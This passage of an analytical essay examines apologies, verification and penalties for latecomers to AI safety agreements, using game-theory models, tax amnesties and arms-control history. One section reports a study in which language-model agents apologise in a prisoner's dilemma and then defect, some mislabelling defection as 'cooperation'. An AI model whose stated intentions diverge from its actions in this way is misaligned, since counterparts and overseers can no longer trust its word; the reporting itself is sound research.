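All these apologies follow a single offence, but a safety agreement runs for years, and its members will break it more than once, sometimes by accident. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) built an evolutionary model of such repeated breaches in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*.

Their model pairs 100 players at random for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average, and players sometimes make the wrong move by mistake. Before the first round, a player can give up 0.25 points to propose an agreement to cooperate in every round. A partner who accepts is bound as well. Whoever defects first gives the other 4 points, and the agreement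 ends. A strategy specifies whether the player proposes, accepts or refuses agreements, whether it cooperates under one, and how it behaves without one. Players tend to copy others who score better.

Without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, cooperated while the agreements lasted and, much like players using grim trigger, defected for the rest of the game once a partner broke one. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this response revenge, and it did better than walking away. Cooperation was still higher than in a population without agreements, reaching about 60% in the best version, because players had more reason to keep their word.

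The researchers then let a player who had defected compensate the partner and continue the agreement. The outcome depended on the size of the payment.

| Compensation | Which players did best |
|---|---|
| Below 1, the cost of cooperating | Fake committers, who agree, defect in every round and apologise each time |
| Between 1 and 4, the penalty for breaking the agreement | Players who cooperate, apologise for their mistakes and accept apologies, at their most common |
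| From 4 to about 7, with a 10% error rate | The same players, but less common |
| Above about 7, with a 10% error rate | Players who do not apologise and take revenge |

Fake committers do well when the compensation that comes with an apology is small. If it is 0.5, a player who defects against an honest partner receives 2 points, hands back 0.5 and keeps 1.5, which is more than the 1 point it would get by cooperating. Its partner loses 0.5 every round, and the agreement never ends because the defector apologises each time. If the compensation is 2, the fake committer keeps 0 points and the honest partner earns 1 point a round, the same as it would with another honest player. Fake committers who wait for others to propose are slightly harder to drive out because they never give up points to set up an agreement, so the compensation must exceed about 1.19 to stop them.

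When the compensation offered with an apology was less than the cost of cooperating, cooperation fell below the level that revenge produced without apologies. A company that breaks the same safety promise every year and makes the same inexpensive gesture each time is close to being a fake committer, and its critics would do better to let the agreement end than to accept the gesture.

Requiring too large an apology drives out honest players, because they make mistakes too. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let players choose their own terms, and those who demanded a larger apology from others than they would offer themselves always did badly. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) review related models in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* and report that raising the penalty for breaking an agreement stops helping once the penalty roughly equals the benefit of cooperation plus the cost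 of making the agreement.

A smaller sacrifice can make an apology believable if the responder can sometimes spot a fake. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models players who defect by accident, then apologise and cooperate again, and "fakers" who apologise and go on defecting. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point, and games last about 20 rounds. When fakers succeeded 95% of the time, honest apology was most likely to take over the population if each apology meant giving up 0.4 points. When they succeeded 90% of the time, the best sacrifice was 0.2 points. When they succeeded less often than that, requiring any sacrifice made honest apology less likely to spread. Even a one in twenty chance of exposure helps a lot in this model, because a faker has to apologise repeatedly and one failure ends the game for it.

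Rosenstock and O'Connor also tried making apologies lower fakers' payoffs more than honest players', and this always helped. A responder can approximate this with terms that burden violators much more than those who comply, such as a penalty clause or a right of inspection.

In their model, when apologizing reduced a player's payoff only slightly, the presence of some unforgiving grim trigger players made forgiveness more likely to spread, because they hurt defectors and fakers most. When the reduction was large, grim trigger tended to win. If apologizing reduces payoffs at all, a population in which everyone plays grim trigger stays that way, because a lone player willing to forgive has nobody to exchange apologies with.

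### Apologies from AI agents

In these models, whether an agent's next move matches its apology depends on the strategy the modeller wrote. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that write their own apologies. Each of four language models played the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The experimenters told both agents how the last round had gone, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's message, and then asked for the next move.

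Many apologies were not followed by cooperation. Mistral Large 3 often apologised even when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In the 30 cases where it knew only the latest round, both agents apologised and then defected every time. Claude Opus 4.8 was more consistent. After defecting against a partner that had cooperated, it cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always cooperated after apologising for their own defection, but their partners often did not cooperate in return. Gemini's partners did so less than half the time.

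In a second experiment, an agent could compensate its partner by taking on some of the partner's penalty points. The table covers the cases where the apologising agent had defected against a cooperator, with 30 trials per model.

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Followed by mutual cooperation | Apologies without compensation | Followed by mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 | 1 | not enough cases |
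| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 | 22 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 | 0 | no cases |

Gemini's results fit the theory of costly signals, and Claude's are the opposite of what it predicts. Mistral transferred points every time, then defected in 12 of the 30 trials, and its partner defected in 29. The agents chose whether to transfer points, so these results don't show that doing so caused any change in behavior. The sacrifice was also partly nominal, because the game ended after the next move and the transferred points never counted toward a final score.

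The wording of the apologies was no better a guide to behaviour. Agents from all four models said they were apologising to repair trust, and then behaved very differently. Some of Claude's and Mistral's messages even proposed "cooperation" on the option that the rules defined as defection. If companies come to use agents like these to negotiate or carry out agreements, an agent's fluent apology will be poor evidence of what it will do next.

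### Checking conduct instead of judging character

A responder who can watch what the latecomer does has less need to guess what type of actor it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a state may refuse to limit its AI development unless it can confirm that its rivals are doing the same, because it may fall behind if they are not.

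Verification lowers the acceptance threshold because a breach does less harm when inspectors catch it early. Suppose the responder loses 200 points from an undetected breach and 2 from one caught early. If inspectors catch nine breaches in ten early, the average loss per breach is 21.8 points and the threshold falls from 97% to 78%, just low enough to admit the latecomer with the costly signature. If they catch 99 in 100, the threshold falls to 40%.

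It also gives an insincere lab a selfish reason to comply, if the lab expects to be caught and penalized. Even a modest chance of being caught can be enough, as it was for penance between the two labs. The responder then no longer needs to know whether the latecomer is sincere, because sincere and insincere labs behave the same way.

Agreeing to inspection is also a fairly good signal. Any company that agrees gives up some privacy, but one that plans to cheat would also give up the gains from cheating, so it has more reason to refuse. This is one reason to take notice when AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their labs.

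But thorough inspections can make it harder to tell whether an actor is sincere. If the insincere comply too, a clean report is equally likely from either type, and a responder who began with a 30% chance of sincerity is still at 30% after ten years of clean reports. Weaker inspections tell the responder more, but they let some cheating go undetected. Suppose that the insincere cheat half the time and inspectors catch half of the cheating, so that an insincere actor has a 75% chance of a clean report each year. Four clean years then raise the chance of sincerity from 30% to about 58%. A responder who wants to lift inspections because of a perfect record should therefore ask whether the actor could have cheated during that time, because otherwise the record is evidence that the inspections worked, not that the actor is sincere.

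Even with verification, states still need a way to respond to breaches. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states fit their AI chips with mechanisms to show that they are following the rules. The chips would not force states to comply. States would comply because they expected the others to retaliate against a breach, probably by ceasing to verify and comply themselves, which would leave everyone in more danger. This threat has the same weakness as grim trigger, because the injured states would also lose by carrying it out.

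Latecomers also raise the question of what they did before they joined. When South Africa and Libya gave up their nuclear weapons work, inspectors had to reconstruct the past programmes. Nuclear inspectors can look for physical traces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors told missile types apart by measuring the neutrons each type gave off. It finds no comparable method for AI that would detect a harmful outcome before it happens. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about checking whether countries follow rules on AI development. They say much of the ideal technology does not exist yet, but physical inspection of data centres can often take its place.

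The two views are compatible because they concern different promises. An inspector can confirm that a lab ran the tests it promised, or trained nothing above an agreed size, but nobody can yet confirm in the same way that the resulting model is safe. A latecomer that wants to be believed would therefore do better to promise tests than safety, but a responder should remember that a lab can keep this promise and still release a dangerous model.

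## Does rewarding latecomers encourage others to wait?

Forgiving a latecomer can encourage other firms to wait, even if its commitment is believable and it has done its penance and passed its inspections. Other firms see that it avoided the cost of the commitment for a year or two and ended up in the same position as firms that had paid from the start. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people who are shielded from the consequences of a choice are more likely to make it. Evidence that the latecomer is sincere does not answer this objection, which concerns the firms that have not joined yet.

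### What a firm gains by waiting

Suppose a firm expects to join a safety agreement eventually and is deciding whether to join this year or next. Complying this year costs *k* points and brings *s* points of benefit, perhaps through access to shared test results or a better reputation. From next year on, membership will be worth *V* points in total after costs, because customers or regulators will expect it by then. A firm that joins next year pays an entry charge, *e*.

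1. If the firm joins now, it gets *s* − *k* this year and *V* next year, for a total of *s* − *k* + δ*V*.
2. If it waits, it gets nothing this year and *V* − *e* next year, for a total of δ(*V* − *e*).
3. Joining now is at least as good when *s* + δ*e* ≥ *k*.

With *k* = 2, *s* = 1 and a discount factor δ of 7/8, the charge must be at least 1.14. A responder could get the same result by raising *s* to 2, for example by giving early members a benefit that latecomers never get.

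If *s* is at least as large as *k*, membership is already worthwhile and nobody gains by waiting. No charge is needed, and treating early and late joiners alike does no harm. This holds for many commitments that amount to little more than a signature. The moral-hazard objection applies to demanding commitments, which are also the best evidence of a firm's sincerity.

The charge also has to be credible. If firms think that the responder may waive it, they discount it accordingly.

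| Benefit of membership this year (*k* = 2) | Charge needed if certain | If waived half the time | If waived nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 5.71 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 2.29 | 11.43 |
| 0 | 2.29 | 4.57 | 22.86 |

The charge also has an upper limit, because a firm that has already waited will pay it only if membership is worth more. If *V* is 10, a charge of 11.43 keeps the firm out for good. Permanent exclusion does the same and is far harsher than the problem requires, since a firm that waited to save 1 point loses 8.75 in present value.

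A flat charge for joining late can fail to deter further delay. If membership still costs more than it brings next year, and a firm would owe 1.14 whenever it joined, the firm would do better to wait again. To prevent this, the charge would have to rise to 2.45 after two years and 3.94 after three, which is everything the firm has saved by waiting, with interest.

### Repeated tax amnesties

Governments have often forgiven latecomers in the hope of getting them to comply. For eight weeks from 15 July 2026, Indiana let many people and businesses settle old tax debts without penalties, interest or prosecution (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026). American states have offered well over 100 such amnesties since the 1980s.

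A tax amnesty is less generous to latecomers than equal treatment in a safety agreement. The taxpayer still pays the tax and is excused only from interest and penalties. A lab that joins a testing agreement a year late, on equal terms, usually never runs the tests it skipped. In the example above, a latecomer is charged 1 under the tax amnesty, when 1.14 is needed, and nothing under equal treatment. So if tax amnesties encourage delay, equal treatment of late safety commitments probably encourages it more.

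The most direct test comes from *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties* (Ross and Buckwalter, 2013). Taxpayers usually hear about an amnesty months before it opens, because legislators debate it and officials advertise it. A firm could withhold its tax payments, use the money as an interest-free loan, and settle up during the amnesty. But of the 106 state programmes in the study, 81 excluded taxpayers who had fallen behind only recently, typically in the eight months before the amnesty, while 25 let them in. If taxpayers were delaying on purpose, revenue before an amnesty should have grown more slowly where recent debts qualified, and it did.

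Ross and Buckwalter estimate that such deliberate delays made up 4.3% to 6.4% of what an average amnesty recovered. A second method, which allows for states having chosen their rules with delay in mind, gives a share of 12.9% to 16.5%. The 4.3% figure is not statistically significant, and the 6.4% figure is significant only at the 10% level, though results were stronger for the taxes that clearly qualified for each amnesty. Under both methods, most of the money came from people who had not planned around the amnesty.

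An amnesty can also lead firms to expect another one. Shevlin, Thornock and Williams summarise their study of state corporate taxes in *An Examination of Firms’ Responses to Tax Forgiveness* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Between 1980 and 2012, 39 states offered a corporate income tax amnesty, and 30 of them did so more than once. They compared firms based in those states with similar firms elsewhere and found that effective state tax rates fell by 0.64 percentage points after a first amnesty, 0.69 after a second and 1.25 after a third or later one. They suggest that an amnesty makes firms think that enforcement is weak and that more forgiveness will follow. Some of the drop may reflect legal tax planning, so the figures show firms becoming more aggressive about tax in general, not just waiting for the next amnesty.

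Italy has offered five general settlements of unpaid tax bills since 2016. *Rottamazioni* (Olmastroni, 2025) compares their terms.

| Settlement | What the state waived | Longest time to pay | Yearly interest on instalments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Penalties and late-payment interest | 2 years | 4.5% |
| 2017 | The same | 2 years | 4.5% |
| 2018 | The same | 4.5 years | 2% |
| 2022 | The same, plus earlier interest and collection fees | 5 years | 2% |
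| Fifth, as proposed in 2025 | As in 2022 | 9 years | 4% |

The first three settlements waived €41 billion. Taxpayers who joined them promised to pay the remaining €58 billion on easier terms but paid only €22 billion. The fifth settlement, which charges 3% interest in its final form, accepts people who defaulted on those earlier ones, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. But it excludes hidden income and mainly covers taxes that people had declared and had not paid.

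Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office says in *Hearing on the management of the fiscal inventory* (2025) that repeated and increasingly generous relief harms compliance because taxpayers come to expect that unpaid taxes will be forgiven or settled on even better terms. Olmastroni tests the rival explanation that people fail to pay because they are poor. If so, new unpaid bills should fall when the economy grows, but in 2024, during an expansion, they reached their highest inflation-adjusted level since 2015. This makes hardship less likely to be the main cause, but it does not show that the settlements were the cause.

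Repeated amnesties do not always have this effect. *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties* (Sanchez Villalba, 2017) studied the Argentine province of Tucumán, whose government used amnesties as a regular source of revenue. The amnesties brought payments forward but did not change revenue in the long run. James Alm, an economist who has written about amnesties for over 35 years, told The Pew Charitable Trusts that their harm is sometimes overstated. The benefits can be overstated as well. New Hampshire's latest amnesty raised $103.8 million, but $79.5 million came from existing audit cases, in which officials already knew about the debt.

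### Rules that make waiting less attractive

Indiana's 2026 amnesty covers only taxes from 2023 or earlier. Legislators approved it in 2025, so nobody could fall behind on purpose to qualify, though the rule also excludes some people who fell behind innocently. A policy on safety commitments could likewise forgive conduct up to a cut-off date, but that date would have to fall before the responder announces the policy.

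Indiana also excludes anyone who used either of its last two amnesties. In *Tax Amnesties, Recidivism, and the Need for Reform*, Alm and Soled (2021) propose a general rule that each taxpayer could use an amnesty only once for a given type of tax. The limit stops people from using one amnesty after another, but someone who has never used one can still wait for the first. A cut-off date doesn't deter people who expect a later amnesty with a later date. With both rules, only people willing to use their single amnesty on a delay can still benefit from waiting.

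The enforcement that follows an amnesty also matters. In the 1980s, states typically paired amnesties with heavier penalties and more money for enforcement, so taxpayers had a last chance to pay before the rules got tougher. In the 2000s and 2010s, many states offered them mainly to raise money. Alm advises states not to hold amnesties, but says that a state that does should hold only one and publicise the tougher enforcement that will follow.

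Cartel leniency makes waiting risky in another way. Under the European Commission's leniency rules, the first member to reveal a secret cartel can escape its fine entirely. The next member that brings valuable evidence gets 30% to 50% off, the one after that gets 20% to 30% off, and later ones get at most 20%. Suppose that the fine is 10 points, that staying silent for another year is worth 1 point, and that there is a one in four chance that another member will confess first during that year. If that happens, the member that waited will pay at least 5 points that it could have avoided by confessing now. Its expected loss from waiting is therefore at least 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points, which is more than the 1 point it gains, so it does better to confess now.

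Reserving the best terms for the first offender to come forward allows a generous reward without encouraging delay. The pressure to come forward disappears if all the offenders are confident that nobody will move first. It is also weaker in safety agreements, since a lab that signs up does not usually expose the others. But an agreement could still offer the next lab to join better terms than the one after it.

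### Paying for a harm to stop

Payments that depend on how much harm the recipient was doing can encourage more harm, which is worse than delay. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying it, and each tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories made more of it while they could claim credits. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in its carbon market in 2013.

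In terms of the waiting model, late entry earned a reward instead of a penalty, and the worst offenders got the largest reward. Critics have made the same complaint about payments to North Korea for halting its nuclear programme. The remedy is to measure the harm before anyone knows a payment is coming, or to pay for meeting a fixed standard instead of for the size of the improvement. Help based on a country's circumstances, like the Montreal Protocol's grace periods for developing countries, is harder to abuse in this way than help based on its past emissions.

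### Rewards and punishments in an AI race

In all these cases, the responder can collect a charge without worrying much about how the latecomer will behave while paying it. That is harder in a race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which pairs of developers compete for a large prize. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them, which saves money and makes it faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers copy those who do well.

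Two calculations divide the model into zones.

1. If everyone is unsafe, they finish races 1.5 times as fast but keep their gains only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster. Unsafe development is therefore better for developers as a group when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* below about 0.33.
2. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival and half against a safe one. If half of all rivals are safe, the unsafe developer earns 4.5 × (1 − *p*) times as much as the safe one. Unsafe conduct therefore tends to spread until *p* reaches about 0.78.

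In the model, when the probability that unsafe conduct leads to disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would do better if all of them were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. Adding developers who play tit for tat doesn't help, because the prize for winning the race matters so much more than the income from each round.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one, though developers who do this also lose some speed themselves. The researchers' examples are reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate to slow a rival, and sharing knowledge or staff to speed one up.

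| Chance of disaster | Better for developers as a group | Effect of punishing unsafe rivals | Effect of rewarding safe rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Can suppress unsafe development if punishment is cheap and strong | Leaves the outcome unchanged |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Reduces unsafe development, even if punishing is inefficient | Beats punishment only if rewards are large and have much more effect than they cost |
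| Above 0.78 | Safe | Little needed | Little needed |

In one case, with a disaster risk of 0.75, rewards did better when a developer gave up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 units to a safe rival's speed. Few developers kept giving rewards for long because safe developers who gave none did better, but the rewards helped safe conduct spread.

Han and colleagues use "over-regulation" to mean suppressing unsafe development when the risk is low. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and that punishment is stronger when developers can establish early that the risk is high. But the finding about over-regulation depends on the model's assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If outsiders also lost as much as the prize is worth in each disaster, unsafe development would be better overall only when *p* was below about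 0.17. If they lost nine times as much, the limit would be about 0.03. For AI systems that could do serious harm to the public, over-regulation is therefore a much smaller worry than the model suggests.

These rewards and punishments depend only on what a developer did in the previous round. Once a latecomer starts taking precautions, it earns the same reward as a developer that always took them, and its punishment ends. So the model supports rewarding safe conduct from now on, but we can't use it to determine whether other developers would delay to get better terms later.

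*Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) finds an incentive scheme that favours early joiners without explicitly penalising lateness. In its model, groups of ten share a fixed incentive budget. Each member can contribute 0.1 of its wealth to avert a possible disaster, and the effort fails if too few do. Rewards work best at first, when few contribute, and sanctions once contributing is common. If both work equally well, the best time to switch from rewards to sanctions is when half the population contributes.

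In most of their comparisons, Góis and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 per group. A lone contributor receives all of it, more than twice what it gave, while five contributors get 0.05 each. After the switch from rewards to sanctions, the budget is used to penalize those who still refuse, so a lone holdout loses 0.25. Waiting therefore means a smaller reward and then a larger penalty. Góis and colleagues also found that when the risk of disaster is low, switching to sanctions too late does much less harm than switching too early.

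### Sanctions only for those who sign

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tried a different solution in the same race. Before a race starts, two developers can agree to take precautions in every round. If both sign, either can be punished for breaking the agreement. A developer that doesn't sign can't be punished, but rivals that would have kept the agreement won't take precautions when racing against it.

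When the risk was low, developers that openly refused to sign did best, so there was no over-regulation. At the lower end of the risk range where safe conduct needs support, the most successful developers signed, kept their commitments and punished those who broke theirs. Unsafe conduct was less common there than when developers could punish but not make agreements. At high risk, most developers behaved safely without signing anything. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

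This model punishes only broken promises, but a developer that refuses to promise is still at a disadvantage because rivals that would have signed no longer restrain themselves. The threat works only if those rivals would stop taking precautions, which might be dangerous for everyone else. Weak sanctions also let developers sign and then break the agreement, much as low compensation let fake committers thrive in Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' model. A latecomer could reasonably face the same sanctions as other signatories for what it does after signing, with no penalty for having stayed out.

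### What happens when a player falls behind

In these race models, slowing a rival does not directly change its strategy, but real competitors may respond to being slowed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar race, using 338 online participants in 172 pairs. Each played a company choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe move advanced the player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced the player by 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

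The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 points available in each round. But a winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for a winner who had made only unsafe moves, and proportionally lower for one who had also made safe moves. Players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in each of the other two.

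The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and players' taste for risk in a separate gamble did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis, and it is fragile. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player had fallen behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those further ahead were instead more likely to make another.

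The rival's last move predicted unsafe play better than falling behind did. When a player had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. For a player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time, that means a chance of about 65%, compared with about 57% after falling one step behind. The experiment cannot show that either caused the change, since each move depended on everything that had happened before.

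Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a player that, like a late adopter, starts with an unsafe move and then plays tit for tat. At a maximum risk of 60%, this strategy did best when players mostly copied whichever strategies were succeeding, although two players who use it against each other never become safe.

### Charging a latecomer without setting it back

Nobody in the experiment penalised anyone for starting late, so it offers only indirect evidence about such penalties, but it does suggest that their form matters. Rivals that respond to a latecomer by cutting their own safety work are making the kind of move that best predicted more unsafe play. Slowing the latecomer's research, or denying it information that everyone else has, may give it a reason to catch up by cutting corners, though the evidence for this is weaker. Requiring it to pay money, publish test results or accept a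 longer period of outside inspection is less likely to have that effect, unless the requirements are burdensome enough to slow it down too.

The size of the charge matters for the same reason. A lab that skipped precautions for a year may have gained a lead, and a charge that only removes that lead does not put the lab behind. In the example, the smallest charge that makes waiting pointless is 1.14, which leaves the firm as well off as if it had joined on time. If firms expect the responder to waive half of all charges, the charge must be 2.29 to deter them, and any latecomer that is charged ends up behind. A responder that often waives charges therefore has to be harsher with the latecomers it does charge, which gives those latecomers the most reason to cut corners.

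## How have states treated latecomers to arms control?

Governments can seldom penalize a state for joining an arms control treaty late. By then the state often has the weapons, no court can enforce a penalty, and the other states may be safer if it joins on easy terms than if it stays out. Sometimes no state has joined yet, because all of them are still arming against each other.

### Small steps that invite a reply

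In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out for rivals that are both already defecting, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side publicly announces a small concession, explains that it wants to lower tension, and invites the other to reply with a concession of its own choosing. It then makes the concession on schedule, without waiting for a promise in return. It follows with concessions of other kinds, which gives the rival time to decide whether they are sincere. It makes riskier concessions only if the rival reciprocates, and it keeps its ability to retaliate throughout.

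In the two labs' game, a lab that tries to end mutual defection by cooperating fully loses 2 points if the other lab ignores it. A step one-tenth that size loses 0.2 points, so ten unanswered small steps lose as much as one unanswered round of full cooperation. Each small step is also weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere lab could accept the same small loss.

President Kennedy carried out the best-known test of Osgood's theory. He knew Osgood's book, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. On 10 June 1963 he announced in a speech that the United States would conduct no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries conducted none. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and within a week the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced an end to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days after the speech. On 5 August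 they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied the episode in 1967 and concluded that it broadly fitted the theory.

There are other explanations for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, and negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958. The opening steps were also easy, because the United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November and the Soviet Union was coming to rely on missiles more than bombers. Osgood did recommend starting with easy steps, but nobody can say whether the governments would have signed the same treaty without those steps.

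### Seven latecomers compared

GRIT suits two rivals of similar standing, but most latecomers to arms control faced a group of states that had already agreed on a rule. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, five states may join as nuclear powers and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects those other members' nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections.

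| Latecomer | Earlier conduct | What others asked | What it received | How others checked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1991 | Secretly built six nuclear weapons | Join the NPT without weapons | An end to its nuclear isolation | IAEA inspections, extended to the weapons programme in 1993 | No known return to weapons |
| France and China, 1992 | Stayed out of the NPT for over 20 years | Not to help others get weapons | Recognition as nuclear powers | Almost no checks | Both tested until 1996, then stopped |
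| India, 2005–08 | Nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 | Inspections of civilian reactors, no more tests | Nuclear trade without joining the NPT | IAEA inspections of the civilian side only | No tests, but a larger arsenal |
| Libya, 2003 | Secretly bought nuclear equipment while in the NPT | Give up nuclear and chemical weapons | Relief from sanctions, diplomatic relations | Inspectors removed or destroyed equipment | NATO bombing in 2011 |
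| North Korea, from 1994 | Gave inspectors an account of its plutonium that did not add up | Freeze its programme, then dismantle it | Fuel oil, food aid, promised reactors | Inspectors on site, until it expelled them | Six nuclear tests |
| Syria, 2013 | Large chemical arsenal | Join the Convention and destroy the arsenal | Escape from threatened American air strikes | OPCW teams removed declared chemicals | More attacks, suspension, then readmission |

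### Joining with something to hide, or nothing to give up

South Africa is the clearest success, and it disarmed before anyone rewarded it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons destroyed on 26 February 1990, the country joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the weapons only on 24 March 1993. So for 20 months South Africa belonged to the treaty without admitting it had built a bomb. The treaty required it to account for its nuclear material but not to disclose past weapons work. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's atomic energy corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

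Other states did not penalise South Africa for building the weapons or for admitting it late, but they did insist on inspections. IAEA inspectors confirmed between April and August 1993 that the dismantlement was complete, although Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that they were still verifying the country's production of low-enriched uranium. Their records were also incomplete, because the government had destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, according to South African History Online. Readmission probably didn't cause the disarmament, since the threat from Soviet-backed forces in the region had receded and the government was preparing to give up white minority rule.

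France and China had much less to change. The NPT defines a nuclear power as a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date had passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no state could rush to test a bomb in order to qualify. France had tested in 1960 and China in 1964, so both could join in 1992 on the terms available in 1968. They faced no penalty for waiting, but joining also required little of them. France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member. It resumed nuclear testing in the Pacific three years after joining, which the treaty allowed. After joining, China sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium centrifuges, and in 1996 it promised to stop helping nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors.

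Their membership still mattered, because it meant that all five recognised nuclear powers belonged to the treaty when its members agreed in 1995, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely.

### India and the critics' forecasts

India missed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later refused nuclear sales to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India faced further sanctions after it exploded five more devices in 1998.

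In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek an exception for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection, tighten its export controls and keep its voluntary halt on testing. The group approved the exception on 6 September 2008. Supporters argued that India would never disarm to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so partial inspection was better than none. Opponents in the United States and elsewhere predicted several consequences.

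| Forecast by critics | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| India would run its reactors on imported uranium and save its own for weapons | India imports uranium, and estimates of its arsenal rose from 60–70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in early 2025 |
| Pakistan would demand the same deal and arm faster | Pakistan asked and the United States refused. Estimates of its arsenal rose from about 60 warheads to about 170 |
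| China would make its own exception for Pakistan | China agreed to build more reactors there, saying that an older contract covered them |
| India would feel free to test again | India has not tested since 1998 |
| Other states would learn that they could wait outside the treaty and still be rewarded | No other state has since built weapons outside the treaty |

Critics of the US-India nuclear deal predicted its regional effects better than its wider ones. Even the growth of India's arsenal is hard to attribute to the deal. Daryl Kimball, a leading critic, warned that India might go from making six to ten weapons a year to several dozen, but estimates imply that it has made about seven a year since 2008. Supporters were also wrong to expect large sales of American reactors. No American company has built a power reactor in India since the deal.

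The forecast about other states waiting matters most for late adopters, but there is little evidence to test it. Almost every state had joined the NPT by 2008, so hardly any remained that could copy India. The treaty is in trouble, but its problems don't clearly come from the Indian exception. Iran Daily's *US-Israel Attacks, Arms Race Shattering NPT* (2026) reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without agreement, the third failure in a row. Russia alone blocked the previous one after invading Ukraine, while several countries were ready to obstruct this one. Meier (2026) writes that the review process is becoming irrelevant.

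### North Korea's repeated deals

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992, and inspectors soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. Three main agreements with the United States and others followed, and all broke down.

1. In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. In return it was to get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors. The oil often arrived late, and the builders never finished the reactors. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret and the oil stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT in January 2003.
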